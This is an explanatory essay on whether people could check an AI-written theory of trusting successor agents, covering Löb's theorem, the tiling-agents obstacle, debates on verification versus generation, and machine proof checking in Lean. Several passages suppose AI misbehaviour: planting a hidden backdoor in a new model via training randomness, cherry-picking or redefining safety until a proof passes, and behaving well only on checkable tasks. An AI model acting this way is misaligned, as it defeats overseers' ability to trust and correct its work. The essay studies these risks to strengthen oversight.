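# Whether humans could check an AI-produced theory of reflective reasoning

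## What a theory of reflective reasoning is, and what would have to be checked

Reflective reasoning is an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning, or about the reasoning of a successor at least as capable as itself. A successor is a later version of the agent, or a new agent it builds, that will act in its place. A theory of reflective reasoning would be an account of when an agent may rely on conclusions it has not reached yet, or on conclusions its successor will reach once the agent can no longer step in. The subject belongs partly to mathematical logic, where the central theorems date from the 1930s and 1950s. It also belongs to AI safety research, because an AI system that rewrites its own program or trains a replacement has to judge a system that may reason better than it does.

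Most models of rational choice put the agent outside its environment, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), so it can model the environment in every detail and never has to think about itself. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, so its model has to fit inside that world and includes the agent as one more physical part.

Nobody has a complete theory of how such an agent should reason. The existing results are partial and mostly concern idealised agents that work by formal proof. Some people propose leaving the rest to capable AI systems, in which case somebody would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

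### An agent that acts only on proof

The easiest agent to study takes an action only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes two such designs. The first is a program that acts in its environment while searching for a replacement program and a proof that the replacement will score higher on the current program's measure of success. When it finds both, it switches. The second is an agent whose goal is a statement in logic, and which takes an action only if it can prove that the action brings the goal about. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it will serve the goal. Each successor needs the same kind of proof before building its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents of the second kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).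 "Tiling" is their word for a design that approves copies and near-copies of itself, and so repeats like a tile.

For example, a controller for a water tank has the goal that the tank never overflows. Let Safe(a) mean "if someone carries out action a, the tank does not overflow". The controller reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and it carries out a only after it finds a proof of Safe(a) in T. Now it has the chance to build a successor on faster hardware. The successor will reason in the same T and follow the same rule, so one would expect the controller to approve.

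The controller cannot settle the matter by working out each thing the successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an informal guide to the 2013 paper, gives this as the "Vingean principle": the parent may prove things about all of the successor's actions at once, for instance by confirming that its motors move only on receipt of a valid proof, but it may not simulate the particular choice. So the controller can establish the following:

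For every action a that the successor takes, T proves Safe(a).

What it needs is slightly different:

For every action a that the successor takes, Safe(a).

The move from "T proves it" to "it is so" looks like no move at all. Two theorems about formal systems block it.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the sentence "there is a proof of φ in T". Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which makes □φ an ordinary sentence of arithmetic that T itself can reason about. Write ⊥ for some fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it never proves ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 then runs: if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥. (T has to contain enough arithmetic, and a computer has to be able to list its axioms. Every system in this story meets both conditions.)

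The theorem gives no reason to doubt T, and people outside T can have excellent grounds for thinking it consistent. A sentence can be true without being provable in a given system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* illustrates this with Gödel's first theorem. A sentence that asserts its own unprovability is unprovable, so anyone outside the system can see that it is true.

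In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that asserts its own provability. Is it provable? Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and he did so by way of something much more general, now called Löb's theorem:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. If φ is a theorem of T, the conditional is trivial, since anything implies a theorem. For every other φ, T cannot prove the conditional, even when it is true. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about colourings of finite sets. It therefore also cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem is true".

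The proof is short. It uses three facts about □. If T proves something, T also proves that it proves it. T proves that □ passes through implications: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). And T proves □φ → □□φ. The last ingredient is self-reference. For any φ there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), so L amounts to "if this very sentence is provable, then φ". T can now prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the definition of L.
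2. □L → □(□L → φ), by putting □ in front of line 1 and passing it through the implication.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by passing □ through once more.
4. □L → □□L, the third fact about □.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.

Nothing so far depends on what φ is. Now suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Then it can go on:

6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L amounts to.
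8. □L, because T has just proved L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The consistency of T, ¬□⊥, is the same statement as □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. Both theorems are very secure, and computers have checked proofs of both line by line.

Little of this proof depends on arithmetic, so any notion of belief or knowledge that obeys the same rules has the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) uses the proof to identify which logics of knowledge conflict with the theorem and to construct others that avoid the conflict. The paper argues against avoiding the problem by forbidding self-referring sentences like L, because humans can reason about such sentences and so an advanced artificial agent will be able to as well.

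### The Löbian obstacle

The controller has shown that T proves Safe(a) for every action a the successor takes. To conclude Safe(a), it needs T to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for each a. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. The controller could therefore approve the successor only by proving in advance that everything the successor might do is safe, which is the work the successor was supposed to do.

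The controller also cannot prove that its successor will avoid an action that T proves would be disastrous. Suppose T proves that opening the inlet fully will overflow the tank. If T is consistent, the controller will never open the inlet fully. The successor, however, will do so if it finds a proof in T, of any length, that this is safe. To rule that out, the controller has to prove that T contains no such proof. Since T already proves the opposite, a proof of safety would make T inconsistent, so showing that there is none amounts to showing that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the controller cannot prove this within T if T is consistent.

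The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that acts on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. The agent has the same trouble trusting its own future self, so the problem doesn't arise from the successor being new.

Adding the missing trust to T as an axiom does not help. If T contained □φ → φ for every φ, with □ still referring to T itself, Löb's theorem would let T prove every φ, including false ones. A weaker repair works for a limited number of successors. Let T+1 be T together with the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in T+1. So an agent that starts in T+3 can build one in T+2, which can build one in T+1, which can build one in T, where the sequence ends. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* compares the supply of trust to a telomere,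 the stretch of DNA that shortens each time a cell divides. Starting higher only delays the end, even if the starting level is infinite, because the levels correspond to ordinals, numbers that continue past the infinite, and any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the one before it. In the hydra game, a player chops heads off a branching tree and new heads grow back, but the player always wins. Peano arithmetic proves this for any given height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. A system that adds trust in Peano arithmetic's proofs does prove it for all heights. An agent that hands over to a successor with a weaker system gives up results of this kind.

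Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the descent, but these have drawbacks that nobody would accept in a working agent. Others are still working on the problem. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly.

### Who should solve it

People who want a theory before AI systems start to improve themselves worry that risk accumulates. If each self-modification has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the system's goals, a thousand modifications ruin them with a probability of about 63%. Yudkowsky thought something like proof was the right standard for the most delicate changes, because a proof adds no such separate risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,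 where the tiling work took place, urges caution for the same general reason with any system that could help create others beyond human level. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that an AI that reasons as well as people do, and shares their values, would judge a proposed successor about as well as people would, so the problem will either be solved in the course of building such an AI or can be left to it. He also doubts that there will be very many modifications. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold, so the relevant number may be in the tens. A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's 2024 post on tiling agents, takes a position between the two. The commenter thinks the obstacle matters for unlimited self-improvement but would rather work on systems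 that keep some fixed top level of reasoning and grow powerful beneath it.

Christiano's proposal assumes an AI with good values and good judgement. People could take the AI's theory on trust if they could confirm both, but otherwise they have to examine the theory itself. Christiano considers the objection that people cannot outsource standards of reasoning. Under this objection, if the designers leave out some valid pattern of inference, the AI will regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that do the same, making the omission permanent. In the Arbital essay, he answers that any effective reasoner will pick up whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, as humans apparently did with logic. That is plausible for arithmetic, where a bad rule soon produces a wrong number. It is less reassuring for a rule about trusting successors, because the prediction that would test the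 rule is about what a more capable system will do once it is running, and people can check that only after the system has been built.

An AI assigned to produce the theory might have its own reasons to want a sound one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a system able to improve itself would, like humans, have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. He allows that some systems might not be capable enough to notice the danger, and that others might solve the problem and improve themselves safely. Whether people should want a theory that protects the AI's goals from its successors depends on what those goals are.

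### What would arrive, and what could be wrong with it

An AI system might deliver a paper called "A safe rule for trusting successors", with ten pages of explanation, a handful of definitions, one main theorem in a formal language, and a formal proof of 40,000 lines. The last section recommends that an AI company adopt the rule before letting its current model help build the next one. The explanation is clear and the claim is simple: an agent that follows the rule never approves an unsafe successor. This could go wrong in four separate ways.

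The proof might be invalid. A step somewhere in the forty thousand lines might apply a lemma outside its conditions, or rely on □φ → φ, the principle that if φ is provable, then φ is true. This looks like common sense to a casual reader, but a system that assumes it about its own proofs can prove anything. A proof assistant, software that checks formal proofs step by step, can do most of this checking.

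The formal statement might not match its explanation. Suppose the explanation covers all successors, but the formal theorem covers only those whose proof system includes arithmetic, is consistent, and proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, no system meets all three conditions, though each sounds reasonable. The theorem is true and its proof is correct, but it applies to no successor that anyone could build. A proof assistant will accept such a theorem, which is called vacuous.

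A statement might also say exactly what its author meant but use the wrong definitions. Suppose an action passes if it is safe or if T proves that it passes. This rule looks reasonable because it is meant to make every chain of such proofs end in a safe action, but it lets every action pass, including opening the inlet. Write P(a) for "a passes", so that P(a) ↔ Safe(a) ∨ □P(a). T proves □P(a) → P(a) from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves P(a). The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* lists the idea among the failed solutions. A paper could prove many correct theorems about which actions pass without showing that any of them is safe.

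A two-line proof exposes that flaw once someone thinks to look for it, but other doubts about definitions can't be settled that way. Many formal treatments define trust as believing whatever the successor proves. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgements more as it treats those of wise peers, as strong evidence that further evidence can overturn. If he is right, a theory that starts from the stricter definition is about the wrong thing, and no theorem inside it will reveal this. Alex Altair works on agent foundations, the attempt to find a mathematical account of what agents are. He writes in *Agent foundations* that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. His test, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, is that a definition should capture the relevant parts of the intuitive concept and give sensible answers on a stock of examples.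 For optimisation and agency, these include a ball rolling downhill, a cap on a bottle, biological evolution and humans. This test is useful, but it depends on a judgement about what counts as sensible.

Finally, the paper might be entirely correct and still not apply to the company's model. The theorem concerns an agent that acts only on proofs in T. The model is a large neural network, and it is far from obvious what in it would count as a proof, or as a rule that it never breaks. Even the tank controller's proof of Safe(a) relies on a description of the pump and the sensors that may be wrong. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that when a goal concerns the environment, proofs about it depend on assumed prior probabilities, and that even working out how actions relate to observations requires assuming that the agent's memory is reliable.

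People disagree about how much this matters. Altair wants theorems that apply to the real world, "even if through a long chain of approximations", and sees no experiment that would currently help him. A long reply under *Agent foundations* objects that people need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework describes something real, and that most elegant mathematics is never put to practical use. Another commenter cites Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments as cases where the thinking came first. But people eventually tested those ideas by building computers and measuring the bending of starlight. The comparable test of a rule for trusting successors would be to let a successor run, and the company wants to know whether the rule holds before it does that.

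## Is checking easier than producing?

A company that receives such a paper gains from it only if checking the paper takes less work, or less ability, than writing it. Many people who want AI systems to take over alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, think it does. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, makes the fullest case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that "evaluation is easier than generation" in most areas of life, including research.

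Football spectators can tell which side is winning, although few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two phones without knowing how to build one. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that measured how often separate committees reached the same decision on a paper. Writing a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

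The 77% agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At 77%, each would still reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, and a shared standard can let through a false result. Leike claims only that the principle holds for getting a paper into NeurIPS.

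Paul Christiano has made the same case in a comment on Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a post that disputes the principle. He thinks people believe checking is easier than producing because they see it whenever they delegate work. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

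Leike also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He grants that his examples do not prove that checking is easier than producing in alignment research, but he thinks they are strong evidence for it.

### Certificates and the class NP

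Leike's first example comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Suppose someone wants to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 45, 52, 68, 77 and 91 add up to exactly 157. The direct method is to try different selections, and eight numbers allow 256 of them. But someone given the selection 14, 52 and 91 can confirm that the answer is yes with two additions. Sixty numbers allow more than a billion billion selections, and confirming a correct one still takes at most 59 additions.

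The selection is a certificate: extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. Complexity theorists use certificates to define a class of problems called NP. A yes/no problem is in NP if there is a checking procedure V with these properties:

- If the answer for an input x is yes, there is some certificate c for which V accepts the pair (x, c).
- If the answer for x is no, V rejects (x, c) for every c.
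- V finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as the square or the cube.

The second property makes certificates attractive for checking an AI system's work. Because V rejects every certificate offered for a wrong answer, the checker doesn't need to consider who supplied the certificate or why.

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, some problems have answers that people can check quickly but cannot always find quickly, which is the formal version of Leike's principle.

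Having certificates for "yes" answers does not guarantee having them for "no" answers. If no selection adds up to 157, showing one that fails does not prove this, and nobody knows a general way to supply a short certificate that all of them fail. Claims that something never happens often have this form. A commenter under Wentworth's post gives the example of a plan that contains no hidden harmful message, where reading the plan does not make it easy to confirm that there is none. The main theorem in the paper on trusting successors is also a claim of this kind, so no number of good approvals would prove it.

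### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the argument from complexity theory assumes its conclusion. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose answers are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore supports the narrower claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is easy, since it can just print "1" and stop. But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If some algorithm H could, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

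In the comments under the post, Christiano replies that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, he can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if he asks for a program whose behaviour is clear and receives one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, he can send it back. That search halts only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if the search does run forever, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does.

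Another commenter argues that checking, in the mathematical sense, means checking a proof, and Wentworth's producer supplied a program without a proof that it halts. If the producer adds a proof, the checker reads it, and rejects the program and proof if the proof is too hard to follow. A different commenter offers an example that was meant as a better counterexample but is also a good test of this reply. Multiplying two large primes is easy, while confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it. But the producer knows the two primes and can give them to the checker, who can quickly test that each is prime and multiply them to confirm the result.

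Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, made a more formal objection. She argued that Wentworth had shown only that one particular way of checking could be harder than producing, whereas P and NP are classes of problems, and for a given problem the checker may use any valid method. Suppose that a producer answers each question x by running an algorithm A, which either finds a proof in some sound proof system or reports that there is none. The checker can ignore whatever the producer sends and run A on x. This takes no more computation than producing did, so for a fixed problem the best way of checking is never harder than the best way of producing. The further claim that checking is sometimes much easier is the claim that P and NP differ, which is unproved.

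### A producer that makes mistakes or chooses what to show

These replies work well when a machine or a careful person can check the reason for an answer. In the example of the two primes, an answer of 91 and 97 fails at once because 91 is 7 × 13, whether the producer was mistaken or dishonest.

Kosoy's argument depends on A finding proofs in a sound system. No such system settles whether a definition of trust is the right one. If a company runs the same AI model twice on that question and gets the same theory both times, it learns that the model's output is stable, but the model may have made the same mistake twice. Her argument also assumes that the checker can run A. A second computer can do that, but people cannot repeat the thinking of a system that reasons better than they do.

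The suggestion that the producer pass on its reason has a different weakness: the producer may not have a reason it can pass on. Leike discusses a model that has a reliable "intuition" that a large number is prime but can offer no evidence. He would throw out any work that relies on the intuition, even if it is right, and accept the loss. This is sound policy for code, but with a theory of reflective reasoning, people might have to reject the correct theory because the system that found it could not show why it was correct.

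Or the producer might sincerely believe a wrong reason. Wei Dai (2026), a computer scientist, distinguishes AI systems that do not really try to solve alignment problems from systems that try but make innocent mistakes. He suspects that the mistakes may be the more serious danger, because people can see a lack of effort even on easy tasks, whereas a system that tries and fails may offer solutions that look good to people and to itself. If people question such a system about its reasons, it will sincerely repeat them.

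Wentworth replied to Christiano that an adversary makes checking hard, because the checker must handle every possible input, including one built to fool it. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He added that AI systems can help by pointing out flaws, which are usually easy to confirm once found.

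In ordinary delegation, a meaningful chance of being caught is enough, because an employer assigns many tasks and a contractor who cheats on several will probably lose the contract. But a company adopts a rule for trusting successors once, and if the rule is bad, successors approved under it may be running before anyone finds out. Leike allows for a version of this problem, in which a malicious system plants a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it in the training code.

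Reviewers can be misled even without an adversary if the producer makes many attempts and people see the best-looking one. Suppose that reviewers accept 95% of sound theories and only 2% of unsound ones, and that 1% of the theories an AI system writes are sound. If the system writes one theory, the chance that reviewers accept it is about 3%. If it writes a hundred and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%, and roughly two thirds of the theories that pass are unsound. If the system can't write a sound theory at all, the chance that at least one of a hundred unsound theories passes is still 87%. Reviewers who see only the theory that passed would overestimate how much their 2% error rate protects them.

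Repeated attempts do no harm when the checker accepts practically no wrong answers, as with formal proofs, unless the system can also change what it is proving. If it fails to prove its theorem for the definition of safety that people care about, it can try nearby definitions until one works, then present that theorem with a valid proof.

### How long a proof has to be

A formal proof in a system T is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom of T or follows from earlier lines by one of T's rules. A computer checks the proof by confirming that each line is allowed, so the time it needs grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Some proof assistants let one short step stand for a long calculation, which then counts towards the length. A person who spent one minute on each line of the 40,000-line proof would need about 670 hours, and a computer would need far less. A commenter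 on Wentworth's post notes that "does this program compute this function?" is unsolvable in general, while "is this a proof that this program computes this function?" is easy.

The difficulty is that the proof may be enormous. No computable function gives an upper limit on how long the shortest proof of a theorem can be, even when the theorem is short. The argument uses the halting problem again:

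1. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of T with n symbols had a proof with at most f(n) symbols.
2. Take any program p and write the sentence "p halts" in the language of T. Let n be its length.
3. Compute f(n), list every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them is a proof of "p halts".
4. If p halts, T proves that it does, because a record of the run from start to finish amounts to a proof. By the supposition, the search finds a proof.
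5. If p never halts, the search finds nothing, provided that T proves no false statements of this kind.
6. The search is finite, so it would decide whether any given program halts, and no algorithm can do that. So f does not exist.

The logician Harvey Friedman found a statement about sequences of finite trees that Peano arithmetic can prove, but only with proofs that have more symbols than a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). No computer could store such a proof, but the statement has a short proof in a stronger system.

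The theorem limits what people can conclude when an AI system delivers no proof, because the theory might be wrong, or it might be right but have no proof that would fit on any machine. The theorem does not affect the checking of a proof that the system does deliver, since that proof was short enough to write down.

Long proofs are also a reason to add axioms. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding one axiom that T cannot prove, such as the statement that T is consistent, can shorten the proofs of some of T's existing theorems by more than any computable function can bound. An AI system could therefore replace an impractically long proof in T with a short proof in T plus an axiom. A computer would check the short proof quickly, but people would have to decide whether to believe the axiom. For a theory of reflective reasoning, the useful axioms are likely to be principles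 of trust. The one that turns T into T+1 is reasonable for anyone who already trusts T, but a very similar one, the axiom that everything the system itself proves is true, makes the system inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

### Tasks that are slow to check

Outside mathematics, Jason Wei's essay on training AI systems, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorts tasks by how much work they take to check compared with solving them. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. For some tasks, checking an answer takes much longer than proposing one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

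Like the diet, a rule for trusting successors takes only a few lines to state, but it can be tested only once successors are running in many different circumstances. Unlike the diet, the rule's justification is partly mathematical, and mathematics can cover infinitely many circumstances at once, though only for agents and environments that fit the mathematical description.

Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Once a mathematics competition has an answer key, or a programming exercise has a set of test cases, judging each new solution takes almost no effort. People could similarly agree, before any AI system writes a theory, on cases that a good theory must get right. For instance, the tank controller must be able to approve a faster copy of itself, and must not approve a successor that would open the inlet fully. A theory that fails any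 of these cases is wrong. Passing them all is weaker evidence than passing the tests for a programming exercise, because nobody has a set of cases known to cover everything a theory must get right.

Wei uses the same observation to derive "verifier's law", the principle that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, preferably within seconds and for many answers at once. Formal proofs can be checked this way, unlike choices of definition. If Wei is right, AI systems will become much better at proving theorems about reflective reasoning than at choosing which theorems are worth proving, and the quality of a theory's proofs will be a poor guide to the quality of the rest of it.

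### Whether people recognise a good argument

Much of an AI system's paper will be ordinary prose explaining why it uses these definitions and assumptions and why the theorem matters for a neural network. Leike (2023) argues in a workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people must be able to judge such reasoning. If they couldn't, a person who discovered a good alignment idea would be unable to convince anyone else, and everybody would have to come up with it independently, which he finds implausible.

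A commenter under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) thinks people are too easily convinced. Informal arguments can look good but contain hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. Putting the argument into formal language doesn't help much, according to the commenter, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the original ones. And if people learn to distrust arguments that seem good to them and keep looking for flaws, it is unclear when they should stop and act.

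Christiano replied that there is "basically no question" that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than inventing one, even though people often make mistakes in judging them. He said the same of good formal definitions. The commenter answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent years learning which attacks a cipher has to withstand, and the commenter guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took roughly a tenth as much effort. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure.

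Both can be right, since Christiano is comparing the effort of producing and checking one more cipher once the field knows what to look for, while the commenter is counting the effort of learning what to look for. Research on reflective reasoning is more like early cryptography, when people had few known attacks to test a proposal against. One known attack on theories of reflective reasoning is the Löbian obstacle, which has already eliminated several plausible ideas. There is little reason to think the list of such attacks is nearly complete.

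Leike's argument about convincing others also depends on who is doing the convincing. Another commenter in the same thread notes that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking safe while being unsafe. Researchers who accept a colleague's idea rely partly on the colleague's good faith, which would work even if they couldn't tell safe proposals from unsafe ones. An AI-produced theory lacks that assurance unless people can get it some other way.

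In his 2022 post, Leike asks whether it would count in favour of AI-written research if a system wrote papers on embedded agency that researchers in that field considered real progress. It would count for something, but he also says in the post that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress, so his test would depend on agreement they seldom reach.

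### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) follow Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

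Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to write down the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call the difficult cases hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, in which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they kept running experiments. In alignment, people could wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe and deploy it before any experiment exposes the mistake.

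Experts disagree about which research proposals are better. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, labeled using experienced safety researchers' preferences. Anthropic deliberately looked for cases on which people agree, yet it estimates that researchers agree with the labels only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those proposals were for empirical work. Researchers would probably find it harder to agree on which of two definitions of self-trust is better, because there is no ready experiment to show who chose well.

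AI assistance might narrow the gap. Leike's talk describes levels of difficulty. People can judge tasks at the first level alone. At the second, they can judge a task, such as writing a large program that may have subtle bugs, if an AI assistant points out the flaws. Above that, they also need help judging the assistant. Leike thinks one level of assistance would already help a lot. But he does not know how to tell which level a task is on, and he worries that an AI system that can tell might behave well only on the tasks people can check.

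In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and reports that Anthropic's team made little headway on such tasks, despite spending much of 2025 on methods for supervising them. He remains hopeful, partly because he expects alignment researchers to be able to read and understand the work of a system at about their own level. That is reasonable for a ten-page explanation from such a system, but it applies less well to a theory from a system that people turned to because they could not work the theory out themselves.

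### Which parts could come with a certificate

Checking the proof is easier than producing it. A complete formal proof is its own certificate, and a proof assistant plays the role of V. A proof with a false step fails the check, whether its author was careful, confused or dishonest.

A certificate can rule out some faults in the formal statement. An AI system could show that its theorem is not vacuous by supplying one successor that meets every hypothesis, along with a proof that it does. No system could do this for the theorem about consistent successors that prove their own consistency, and the missing example would reveal that the theorem is vacuous. But a proof assistant cannot check whether the statement matches its explanation, because that depends on what people meant, which nobody can give it as an input.

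There seem to be certificates that a definition is bad, but none that a definition is good. The short Löbian proof that a rule lets every action pass is an excellent certificate that the rule is bad, and a clear counterexample can serve the same purpose. A certificate that a definition is good would need an agreed formal standard, and setting that standard is the main purpose of a theory of reflective reasoning. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* observes that fields where work is easy to judge, such as mathematics and physics, already have robust formulations of their central concepts, and that foundational research on agency aims to find such formulations for agency.

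A computer-checkable proof could cover part of the theory's application to a real model. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so it is possible in principle to prove that its outputs obey some rule for all inputs in a specified range. For a large model, such a proof is far beyond current methods, and it would hold only for inputs in that range.

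## Checking the proofs by machine

People can check the proof more reliably than any other part of the AI system's paper, because a proof assistant can check it for them. Mathematicians turned to this kind of software partly because human referees could not always fully verify a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. In 2003 Hales announced a project to formalize the proof, which means translating it into a language in which a computer can check every step. He finished in 2014.

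Many mathematicians now use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. Lean is both a proof assistant and a general programming language. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every object in Lean has a type. For example, 3 has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. If P is the statement "the inlet is closed" and Q is the statement "the tank does not overflow", then an object of type P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So if h has type P → Q and p has type P, then h(p) is a proof of Q.

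Suppose an author wants to prove that Q follows from P → Q and P. The check then goes like this:

1. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, writes the statement in Lean.
2. The author writes a proof, usually as a series of instructions such as "apply h" or "simplify both sides".
3. A large program called the elaborator follows the instructions and builds a proof term, which spells out the whole proof in a much smaller language. Here the proof term is h(p).
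4. The kernel, a small separate program, works out the type of the proof term. Since h turns proofs of P into proofs of Q, and p is a proof of P, the type of h(p) is Q.
5. The kernel compares this type with the statement and accepts the proof only if they match.

If the author had offered p alone, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because p has type P and the kernel needed type Q. A fault in the elaborator normally does no harm, because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator builds. The kernel also calculates where it has to. For example, it checks that 2 + 2 = 4 by computing the left side and comparing it with the right.

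The kernel would catch the most likely mistake in the paper on trusting successors, which is to use □φ → φ without proving it. In a Lean proof about a formal system T, □φ states that a certain coded proof exists, and φ is a different statement, so the kernel does not accept a proof of □φ as a proof of φ. The author has to prove □φ → φ separately, and whether that is possible depends on T. If T is Peano arithmetic, the author can prove it, because Lean's theory is much stronger than Peano arithmetic and can prove that all its theorems are true. If T is as strong as Lean's own theory, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof in general, and the author has to assume □φ → φ.

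Lean allows such assumptions. Authors can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem they were supposed to prove, and the kernel will accept it without proof. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in a lemma thousands of files away. Most of modern mathematics needs only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the last is a form of the axiom of choice. Authors can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. Lean accepts the gap with a warning and adds a special axiom to the list of every theorem that relies on it. So a reviewer who sees only the three standard axioms on the list knows that the author has neither left a gap nor assumed □φ → φ, unless the checking itself has gone wrong.

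### What people still have to trust

A successful check leaves several things that the kernel can't confirm:

- The statement and all the definitions in it have to mean what people think they mean, which the kernel has no way of testing.
- Lean's theory, including the three axioms, has to be consistent. If it could prove a contradiction, it could prove anything.
- The kernel has to implement that theory correctly.
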